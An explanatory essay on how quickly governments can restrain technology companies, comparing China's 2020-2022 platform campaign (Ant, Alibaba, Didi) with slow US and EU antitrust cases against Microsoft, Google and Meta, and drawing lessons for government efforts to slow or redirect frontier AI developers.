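# How quickly governments can restrain leading technology companies, and what that means for the AI race

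## What it means for a government to constrain a technology company abruptly

An abrupt constraint is a government act that forces a company to stop or change a major activity within days or weeks. Governments usually change what technology companies do through statutes, investigations and lawsuits that run for years, but they occasionally act within days. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant two days before trading was due to begin. A US order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, to withdraw two of its most capable models worldwide.

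Could a government that wanted to slow or redirect its frontier AI developers do so in time? These companies train models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among its open research problems whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the power to do so. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt, but the question does not depend on sharing that view.

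*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) counts something as control only if people can use it while intervention can still alter the outcome. Legislation often comes too late to meet that test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act. Meanwhile, the length of task that Anthropic's models can reliably complete alone has doubled roughly every four months, according to a company figure that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If that rate held, task length would increase 64-fold in the two years it might take to pass a law. Task length is only one measure, and the figure comes from the developer, but even half the rate would mean an eightfold increase.

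A government's ability to constrain companies abruptly matters more in an AI race, in which companies or states speed up AI development for fear that a rival will get there first. A company that would prefer to go slower may not dare to. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic believes that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A government that can stop every developer in its territory at once removes the fear of domestic rivals, but not of foreign ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting an industry that is fighting for market share set the pace, and points out that the executive calling for restraint runs the company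 that is winning.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It requires legal authority, information and means of enforcement. A government can have plenty of one and little of another, and the one it lacks most usually limits what it can do.

Governments have little explicit legal authority to stop an AI system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. No AI-specific American instrument grants the power to halt a system in operation. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, but doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. Officials who need to act quickly therefore use powers written for other purposes, as the US government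 did with export controls in June 2026. The legal position also depends on what the government is restricting. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes licensing the release of models from classifying the research behind them, and finds that both raise unsettled questions under the First Amendment's protection of speech and under administrative law. Classification probably faces the stronger speech objection, since a research paper is plainly expression.

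To restrain a company quickly, officials have to know what it is building, how dangerous that is and where the computers are. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that without this information a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. He recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials also have to be able to act on what they learn. Perez distinguishes two parts of any power to stop a company: what evidence is enough to justify intervention, and whose expertise prevails when the company and the government disagree.

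Enforcement covers fines, licences, court orders and physical control of equipment. It also depends on technology, because some systems have no practical point at which anyone can stop them. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he analysed, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The incidents are varied and few resemble a confrontation between a state and a frontier developer, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how such a confrontation would go. The distinction between legal or institutional gaps and technical ones is more useful.

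### Two kinds of state power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without "routine, institutionalised negotiation" with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is taxation at source. A modern government can assess and collect tax on a person's income without asking that person's neighbours or kin, which no state could do before about 1850. A state can be high or low in each kind of power, independently of the other, which gives four ideal types.

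| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann called capitalist democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". He argued that they can reach nearly any individual within a day, yet are "feeble in relation to dominant groups". Large technology companies are among the most dominant private groups, so his scheme suggests that authoritarian states would act against them quickly and democracies would negotiate at length. The June 2026 order does not fit this well, because American officials got a leading company to comply with a directive without publishing its text or stating its legal basis.

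When a government restrains a company, despotic power mostly affects how soon it issues the order, and infrastructural power mostly affects whether the order has a lasting effect. A ruler who can halt a training project with a phone call, but whose officials cannot count the chips in the country, will not find out if the project resumes elsewhere. Mann also thought that the authoritarian regimes of the 1930s and 1940s had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that Britain mobilised its society more fully for the Second World War than either Germany or the Soviet Union did.

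### How a frontier developer works

Development means building and training a model, and deployment means giving people access to it. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. To develop a model, a company raises money, buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, and runs them together in data centres to adjust the enormous set of numbers that make up the model until its outputs improve. Staff then refine and test the model, the company deploys it, and the revenue helps to pay for the next one.

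Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are the valuable product of training, since anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. They are also easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody yet has a way to prove to an outsider that every copy has been deleted.

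Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Every customer request is processed on those servers, so the company can refuse requests from one customer, one country or everybody. A government can therefore end access just by compelling the company to refuse requests.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so people can download them and run the model on their own machines. A government cannot recover those copies by issuing an order to the developer. If a developer has shared weights only with a limited group, Barnett thinks authorities might still prevent further spread but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

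A government can constrain a developer at several points along this chain. The first is capital, though cutting it off works slowly on a company with reserves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. Anthropic also had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, so a prolonged loss of access to investors would eventually hurt. Its filing for a stock listing shows $417 billion of those commitments as future leases of compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

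Chips and data centres are easier to control, because so few companies supply them. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres. One proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), relies on this scarcity and would let only developers that accept oversight buy the newest chips in quantity. Developers also rent much of their capacity, so a government could put pressure on their suppliers instead of on the developers themselves. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of suppliers' filings by capefearadvisors, lists Google and Amazon as Anthropic's largest sources of compute, with a further contract from SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month.

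Control over chips limits the training of a model much more than its later use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on only a few. Better training methods weaken this control further. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. On the low estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years; on the high estimate, it would need fewer than 30. Because this range is so wide, it is very uncertain how long control over chips will remain effective.

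A government can also constrain a company through its researchers and customers. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government could track them, but they can resign or move abroad. The government can reduce the company's revenue by forbidding sales to some customers or by ending its own purchases. Where the law allows it, refusing permission to release a model would be the most direct constraint. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the US government block models that independent tests show to be unacceptably dangerous.

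### Stopping, slowing and redirecting

People who speak of "stopping AI" may mean any of three things. The first is stopping a product, which means taking a model or service away from its users. Success is easy to observe, often within hours, but the developer's training clusters can keep running. The second is slowing development, so that it takes longer for a more capable model to exist anywhere inside the company. This requires measures that affect training and research. The third is redirecting development, which means changing what the company builds or how it builds it, for instance by requiring particular safety techniques or extra caution in some kinds of research.

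"Slowing" AI development can mean anything from a two-week wait to a moratorium lasting decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and asks instead for legal speed limits. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Amodei proposes that the law set the first of these waits at 60 to 90 days. Barnett and Scher describe a short-term pause of months to years, followed by a moratorium that could last decades.

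Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same machinery to steer or slow AI development as to halt it, because in each case it must be able to monitor what developers are training. He limits the claim to governments that want high assurance. Regimes based on legal liability or companies' own reports need less monitoring. Stopping a product requires hardly any, so a quick product stop is weak evidence that the same government could slow development.

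A government that compels a company to slow down does not need the company's consent. Doubts about whether companies would agree to slow down are therefore a good reason to distrust voluntary pauses, but a much weaker objection to compulsion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa raised such a doubt when he told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of anyone slowing down, since Elon Musk, for one, would never agree.

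### Five measures for comparing cases

The following measures put a suspended stock listing, an antitrust suit and an export ban on one scale, though the three seem to have little in common.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Speed | Time from the government's decision to the change in what the company does |
| Reach | Which activities change: sales, deployment, training or research |
| Selectivity | How closely the effects stay with the intended target |
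| Duration | How long the constraint holds |
| Reversibility | How fully the government can undo the effects if it changes its mind |

Speed here means the time from a government's decision to its taking effect, so it excludes the months an agency may have spent preparing. An order that takes effect in an afternoon can follow a year of investigation, which the public record often omits. How selective an order is in practice depends on the company's systems as much as on the order's wording. The June 2026 order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

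A constraint can have lasting effects even if the government lifts it after three weeks, because investors may already have repriced the whole industry. Irreversible losses also occur when a government does not act. Among the possible results of inaction, Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, the spread of chips into untracked hands as difficult to reverse, and both progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. These are one researcher's judgements, but the one about release is hard to dispute for a model whose weights have been published. A government that is unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore has a reason to act before release, though it risks doing lasting damage to a company over a model that would have been harmless.

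## How China restrained its internet platforms from 2020 to 2022

The platform campaign was a series of regulatory actions against China's internet companies, mainly from November 2020 to 2022. More than half a dozen central agencies took part, and their tools ranged from a stock exchange's listing rules to a joint directive from the Communist Party and the cabinet. Some orders took effect overnight, while others took months or years to change anything, and most of them left the company's main service running.

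### Ant's listing

Ant, an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba, ran the payments service Alipay, which had more than a billion users. In August 2020 it applied to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, hoping to raise $37 billion, more than any previous listing. Kwan's *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China* shows that Ant by then earned more from small loans than from payments. Around 500 million people took out consumer loans through its platform in the year to June 2020. Ant collected fees for arranging its small loans but carried the risk on only 2% of them, because partner banks and outside investors supplied 98% of the money. Regulators feared that so much lending, with so little of Ant's own money at risk, could destabilise the financial system.

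On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder and Ant's controlling shareholder, attacked financial regulation at a summit in Shanghai. According to an unofficial translation, *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech* (2020), he likened the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, to a "seniors club" and accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lend against collateral. He also said that Ant had set the price of its shares the night before.

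The regulators responded nine days later, on 2 November. The central bank, the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration jointly summoned Ma and Ant's chairman and chief executive, as China Daily reported in *Ant Group's IPO suspended*. That night the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules on online micro-lending that would require Ant to fund at least 30% of every loan it made jointly with a bank. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, which was due on 5 November, and Ant called off its Hong Kong listing.

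The exchange could suspend Ant's listing without anyone finding that Ant had broken a law. *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) relied on one article of the national measures for registering share offerings and one article of the exchange's own listing rules. The exchange reasoned that the summons and the changed regulatory environment were material events, so Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or for disclosure. The micro-lending rules were only a non-binding draft for public comment, but publishing them was enough to make Ant's prospectus out of date.

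Changing Ant itself took far longer. In further orders on 26 December 2020 and 12 April 2021, regulators told Ant to return to its core payments business, stop unfair competition and form a financial holding company, which would bring the whole group under capital requirements. According to a Peterson Institute for International Economics analyst in a DigiChina (2023) forum at Stanford University, Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and would keep only 35% of its credit-scoring operation, and Ma lost control of the group. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant nearly $1 billion. Lilian Zhang (2023) reports in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* that observers took the fine as a sign that the campaign was over.

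### The antitrust case against Alibaba

Later in November 2020, Chinese authorities summoned 27 large internet companies and lectured them about monopolistic practices. The antitrust agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, quickly issued a guideline on internet monopolies. It raided Alibaba on 24 December. The case concerned a practice called "choose one of two", in which Alibaba pressed merchants to sell only on its marketplaces and punished those who used rivals, for example by making them less visible in searches.

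On 10 April 2021 the agency fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for restricting its trading partners without justification, which the Anti-Monopoly Law bans. According to Mondaq's *Alibaba Fined 18.2 Billion Yuan for Monopoly*, the fine was 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China, which came to 455.7 billion yuan. The investigation took less than four months. Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021) notes that an earlier case against the American chip company Qualcomm took 15 months.

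Much of that speed came from Alibaba's cooperation. The agency published its decision four days after sending its formal objections on 6 April, because the company waived its right to comment, mount a defence or ask for a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Cooperation probably also reduced the fine. The law allows fines of up to 10% of revenue, and Qualcomm had paid 8%. Alibaba's executives said neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect the e-commerce business.

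The agency attached an "administrative guidance letter", the first in Chinese antitrust enforcement. Its 16 requirements covered not only exclusivity but also data protection, merger filings and opening Alibaba's platforms to other companies' services. Alibaba had to report on its compliance for three years. Three days after the fine, the agency and other government bodies called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct similar practices. Each had to publish a pledge to obey the law. The Alibaba case therefore changed practices across the industry without a separate investigation of each company.

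### Didi

Didi was China's dominant ride-hailing company. Months before Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data, urged the company to delay the listing and examine its network security, as Lau (2021) recounts in *The year since Beijing canceled the world's biggest IPO*. Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion, surprising officials who had assumed it would wait.

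On 2 July the administration's Cybersecurity Review Office opened a review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users. The office based the review on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and a set of review measures from 2020, according to the notice in DigiChina's *CAC Announces 'Cybersecurity Review' of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021). The 2020 measures dealt mainly with purchases of network equipment and services by operators of critical infrastructure, and did not require companies to seek approval before listing abroad. On 10 July the authorities published a draft revision that would require any company holding the personal data of more than a million users to seek approval before a foreign listing.

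On 4 July, a separate order under the Cybersecurity Law required Chinese app stores to remove Didi's main app for illegally collecting personal information. On 9 July, the regulator ordered the stores to remove 25 more Didi apps, as Caixin reported in *Didi Hit With 25 More App Removals as China Ramps Up Sanctions* (2021). Neither order stopped the ride-hailing service. In its statement on the takedown, DiDi (2021) said that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the company was otherwise operating normally.

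The restrictions then gave regulators leverage over Didi's New York listing. Didi told shareholders that it could complete the review only if it left the New York Stock Exchange, according to TechNode's *Didi said cybersecurity review completion a prerequisite for new listing* (2022). It also couldn't restore its apps without delisting. On 23 May 2022, shareholders approved the delisting with more than 96% of the votes cast, Feng reported in *Didi shareholders give green light to New York delisting*.

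On 21 July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chief executive and president one million yuan each. It listed 16 violations, going back to June 2015 and covering 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. It also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" with earlier instructions, according to the official explanation translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022). Two of the three data laws the regulator invoked took effect after its review began. It withheld its findings on national security, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the response.

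Didi resumed registering new users on 16 January 2023, after 18 months. Its market share was 90% before the review and 70% from March to August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023), but it was still the market leader. Its revenue fell by 13% in the last quarter of 2021, as Reuters reported in *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod*, though the pandemic accounts for some of that.

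### Tutoring and games

Two measures in the summer of 2021 applied to whole industries. One was a directive on after-school tutoring in primary and middle school subjects, issued on 24 July by the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet. It required tutoring companies to register as non-profit institutions and barred them from raising money on the stock market. This was the harshest act of the campaign because it abolished the companies' business model and forced them to abandon their core product. In early 2023, specialists described the sector as "decimated" and "obliterated".

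The limits on games were much narrower, and adults could play as before. On 3 August a newspaper affiliated with the state news agency Xinhua called online games "spiritual opium". On 30 August the National Press and Publication Administration issued a notice that allowed companies to serve minors only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

### Why regulators could move so fast

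Officials had been preparing for years. The central bank began tightening its oversight of financial technology companies in 2018, and in the summer of 2020 it issued draft rules to curb risks from digital lending. Work on the two data laws also started in 2018. In 2019, the State Council published an agenda for the platform economy that foreshadowed many of the later interventions. The one day between Ma's summons and the suspension was therefore only the last step. Ant had been trying to stay ahead of its regulators. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, told The Wire China that Ant pushed its listing forward "at lightning speed" while the central bank was still pursuing it.

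Once China's leadership wanted action, several agencies could take it. Finance, competition, data and publishing each had its own regulator, and none needed the others' consent to act against a company. A platform that lent money, collected data and dominated a market could face action from three or four of them at once. The agencies were competing to show results, whereas overlapping jurisdictions often slow governments down because agencies have to agree with each other.

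The statutes gave regulators wide discretion. Terms such as "national security" and "public interests" have no fixed limits, and the Cyberspace Administration could extend measures written largely for procurement to a ride-hailing app. Where a rule was missing, officials drafted one within days or weeks. The tutoring directive didn't need a legislative vote.

Courts played almost no part. Wolters Kluwer thought it highly unlikely that anyone would appeal the Alibaba decision. Zhang attributes the regulators' freedom to weak checks and balances and to companies that cooperate more than is usual elsewhere. Companies had good reason to cooperate, because they would need the same officials' approval for years. A platform that offers short videos needs a licence from the Cyberspace Administration, a company going public needs an exchange, and an app needs an app store. Regulators could withhold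 any of these without shutting down a server or seizing property.

China's officials had both kinds of power that Mann distinguished. They could act without negotiating, and they could reach companies through exchanges, banks and app stores that obeyed them. They were less well informed. Didi's listing surprised them, and they had no rule that would have stopped it.

### Zhang's model and the Didi case

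Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) gives a general account of Chinese regulation. Its "dynamic pyramid" model has three elements, which Zhang summarised for Tech Policy Press in *How China Regulates Tech* as hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Hierarchy means that regulators answer to the leaders above them, not to the public, so they watch for changes in what those leaders want. While Beijing was promoting internet companies to drive growth, especially from 2015, agencies avoided strict action even when rivals complained about Alibaba. Zhang's earlier article, *Agility Over Stability* (2022), describes the leaders' own "chronic deficit of information". In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* (2024), Zhang argues that bad news travels up the hierarchy so inefficiently that problems become serious before anyone responds.

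This makes regulation volatile. When the signal changed in late 2020, agencies that had done too little began to do too much. Harsh action showed loyalty and let an agency expand its jurisdiction while its rivals were expanding theirs. The volatility makes the system fragile, because investors come to expect sudden intervention and overreact to minor news. For example, the market reacted badly in December 2023 when the games regulator published draft rules, even though they had already circulated among lawyers. Such reactions make regulators reluctant to act at all, which leads to another period of neglect.

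The Didi case fits much of this model. The regulator said the violations began in 2015, but it did not impose the large penalty until seven years later. The Cyberspace Administration also extended its authority, since the draft of 10 July gave it a say over foreign listings, which one would expect securities regulators to oversee. The restrictions were lifted in January 2023, at the same time as a general change of policy, as the model would predict.

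Other parts of the case fit Zhang's model less well. Zhang's article describes Chinese companies as "pliant", but Didi ignored advice to delay its listing, and Ant had rushed to market ahead of new rules. Both gave way only after formal action, so it would be more accurate to say that such companies obey orders but will risk ignoring warnings. A source also told Reuters in May 2022 that the Didi investigation was not high on central leaders' agenda. If that is right, hierarchy is a weaker explanation. Zhang could reply that an agency may overreach without close direction from the top, and that a case can easily drag on for a year when nobody senior is watching it. That is plausible, but a model is hard to refute if it can explain events whether or not leaders were paying close attention. Zhang also built the model partly from this campaign, so Didi's case is more useful as an illustration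 of it than as confirmation.

A simpler explanation for some of the same facts is that the Cyberspace Administration would have preferred to prevent the listing, lacked a clear power to do so, and punished Didi afterwards with the powers it had. On this view, the sudden action in July 2021 resulted from a gap in the state's authority. A legal requirement to seek approval before listing would have been less dramatic and cost everyone much less, including the investors who had just bought the shares.

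### What the campaign left alone

Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, argued in the DigiChina forum that the campaign was neither about "tech" nor a "crackdown". It left robotics, business software, semiconductors and biotechnology nearly or completely untouched, and venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intense year. Beijing didn't want to get rid of the platforms, since its policy documents kept stressing their importance to development. Creemers prefers the word "rectification" for every sector except tutoring. He also points out that "crackdown" suggests something temporary, whereas Beijing meant its new approach to governing large platforms to last.

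His claim about scope is well supported. Kwan instead distinguishes private from state-owned companies, and notes that the measures affected only private ones, while antitrust enforcement apparently spared the state banks. Both claims can be right, because a campaign can leave chips and robotics alone and still affect only private companies in the sectors it covers.

The main orders affected fundraising, new customers, contract terms and, in tutoring, the right to make a profit. None limited what a company could research. The two AI regulations that the Cyberspace Administration developed in this period dealt with products in use, namely recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. As a result, platforms let users switch recommendations off. Beijing also redirected some resources into technologies it wanted to speed up. Alibaba and Baidu put more money into chip design and AI, and Zhang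 thinks the campaign helped the state steer investors towards "hard tech". The campaign therefore provides strong evidence that Beijing can discipline companies in sectors it considers dispensable, but hardly any evidence about whether it would slow a technology it regards as strategic.

For over a decade, regulators had also let Alibaba and Tencent, the country's largest games and messaging company, buy other companies with little scrutiny. Many of these deals involved variable interest entities, offshore structures that give foreign investors contractual control over businesses they may not legally own. Officials were unsure whether the structures were lawful, so the commerce ministry avoided reviewing mergers that involved them. By 2020 the big platforms' positions were hard to undo. Zhang found in 2024 that competition had hardly changed. Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share,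 but few new companies had entered, and the cost of complying with the new data rules hurt small companies most. If one aim was to open up these markets, the campaign largely failed.

### Why the campaign eased

A 2025 study of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, explains the change of course as part of a cycle driven by economic growth and confidence in China's technology. In this account, the leadership tightens control when both are high and loosens it when they fall, to help companies grow and catch up.

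The study divides the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 Beijing invested heavily and regulated little, because it believed it was behind. It then tightened regulation until late 2022. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, many in the party thought China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, and growth of 8.4% in 2021 made the economic damage look bearable. The third period began when growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, protests broke out against pandemic lockdowns, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November showed how far Chinese AI had fallen behind. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June.

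Official signals largely match this account. In December 2022 the annual conference that sets economic policy pledged support for platform companies. In January 2023 the central bank's party chief, Guo Shuqing, said the correction of the platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete". That month regulators also let Didi register new users again, and a professor invited to address the national legislature argued that stifling platforms would stunt the digital economy.

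Slow growth is a likelier cause of the easing than the shock over AI, because Vice-Premier Liu He was already calling for support for the platform economy in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The AI shock may have reinforced the easing but cannot have started it. The start of the campaign fits Carnegie's theory less well, because regulators stopped Ant's listing in 2020, when China's economy grew by only 2.3%, the lowest rate since the reforms of the late 1970s. Kwan thinks the pandemic made leaders more anxious about every kind of risk, which would make insecurity a reason for tightening rather than easing. In the theory's favour, China was recovering sooner than other countries by late 2020, and the harshest measures came during the rebound of 2021.

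Carnegie's pattern also rests on little more than one full cycle. The study acknowledges that the two drivers have diverged since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones while the wider economy stayed weak. Chinese policy has become harder to predict as a result. If the pattern holds, Beijing is least willing to restrain its technology companies when it believes they are losing.

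### The campaign on the five measures

| Measure | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | High for blocking, low for restructuring | Ant's listing stopped a day after the summons, and Didi's registrations stopped at once. Alibaba's fine took three and a half months, and Ant's reorganisation took more than two years |
| Reach | Narrow, except in tutoring | Fundraising, new users, contract terms and minors' playing hours changed. Existing services and research continued |
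| Selectivity | High in the orders, low in the effects | Regulators mostly named particular companies, but share prices fell across the sector |
| Duration | Mixed | Didi's restrictions lasted 18 months. The tutoring rules and the changes to Ant's ownership had no end date |
| Reversibility | Low | Didi regained its apps but not its New York listing, and investors remained wary in 2024 |

Regulators kept much of the control they had gained. State-linked funds bought more "golden shares", tiny stakes in platform companies that come with a board seat and a veto over some decisions, including stock-market listings. An analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group warned in the DigiChina forum that the shares could force companies to put government priorities ahead of profit. Zhang was less worried, because the funds had so far bought them only in social media companies, mostly so that officials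 could oversee content, and the board representatives had used their influence sparingly.

Platform regulation has since become more explicit. In October 2025 the authorities began testing a list of 49 prohibited practices in eight categories, starting with hotels and restaurants, according to Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026). The list covers price controls, manipulation of platform rules and violations of consumer rights. Companies can read such a list in advance, whereas Ant faced a rule published three days before its shares were due to trade.

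## Why antitrust cases in the United States and Europe move slowly

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, forbids companies from agreeing to restrain trade and forbids dominant companies from shutting out rivals. Chinese officials fined Alibaba under China's version of the law less than four months after raiding its offices. The US government took six years to finish its case against Microsoft, and its cases against Google and Meta, both filed in 2020, are still on appeal.

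### How a monopoly case proceeds

A company may legally have a monopoly in the United States, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids it to win or keep one by excluding competitors instead of outperforming them. The government therefore has to prove what market the company competes in, that the company dominates it, and that its conduct harmed competition. The company can reply that the conduct benefited consumers. Most of the evidence is in the files of the company, its customers and its rivals.

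A case begins with an investigation, in which agency lawyers demand documents and interview competitors. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then files a complaint in court. During discovery, both sides collect documents and question witnesses under oath. The judge holds a trial on liability to decide whether the company broke the law. If it did, the judge holds a separate proceeding on the remedy. Either side can then appeal. The company can usually carry on as before until a remedy takes effect.

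The table measures time from the complaint, because investigations rarely have a clear start date. The FTC began investigating Meta about 18 months before suing it, and officials had been looking into Microsoft on and off since 1990.

| Stage | Microsoft | Google (search) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start of trial | 5 months | 2 years 11 months | 4 years 4 months |
| Start of trial to liability ruling | 1 year 5 months | 11 months | 7 months |
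| Liability ruling to remedy | 2 months | 1 year 4 months | None, as Meta won |
| Appeal | 1 year, then 3 more years for a new remedy and a second appeal | Unfinished since January 2026 | Unfinished since January 2026 |
| Total by December 2026 | 6 years 1 month | Over 6 years | Almost 6 years |

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system, partly through contracts that made it hard for Netscape's rival web browser to reach users. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company in April 2000 and in June ordered it to split into one company for operating systems and another for applications. A year later the appeals court upheld his main finding of liability but threw out the break-up, partly because he had not held a hearing to take evidence on the remedy and had talked privately to reporters about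 the case. The Justice Department then stopped seeking a break-up and settled. A new judge approved limits on Microsoft's contracts and conduct in November 2002, and the appeals court upheld them in June 2004.

The Google case concerns the company's payments to Apple, phone makers and browser companies to make Google the default search engine. These deals cost Google more than $26 billion a year and closed roughly half the search market to rivals, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. He then heard three weeks of evidence on the remedy, issued a 223-page opinion in September 2025, and entered judgment that December. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with qualified competitors and to supply them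 with search results and advertisements for five years. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement.

The restrictions last six years, and most were due to take effect in mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. In October 2026 Google was still complaining to the court that officials wanted measures beyond what the judge had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Google has appealed against the whole decision, arguing that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government has also appealed, seeking a ban on the payments, but it no longer seeks a sale of Chrome. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments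 as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but as of 21 October the court had not set a date.

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, alleging that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate them as competitors. The agency wanted the court to separate the three services, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in June 2021, allowed an amended one to proceed, and held a trial in spring 2025. On 18 November 2025 he ruled for Meta. He found that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta's market excluded TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included them, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*.

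European cases can take even longer, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates companies and issues decisions itself, without a trial first. It spent more than six years investigating how Google displayed its shopping service in search results before fining the company in 2017, and the EU's highest court did not settle the case until 2024.

### How delay changes the outcome

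A long case gives the market time to change, which can alter the result. The FTC sued Meta under a provision that lets courts stop only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will", as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains. The FTC therefore had to show that Meta was a monopolist in 2025, rather than when it filed the case. Judge Boasberg wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* that the social media landscape "has changed markedly" over five years. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* partly blames the FTC's defeat on the length of the litigation.

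In the remedy phase of the Google case, Judge Mehta thought that letting Google keep paying to be the default search engine had become "more palatable" since his liability ruling, because AI companies now had the money to compete with it. The US Department of Justice disagrees. It argues that these companies may have only a brief opportunity to challenge Google, and could lose it if Google keeps spending its monopoly profits to hold them off. Both arguments depend on an AI industry that barely existed in its present form when the case began.

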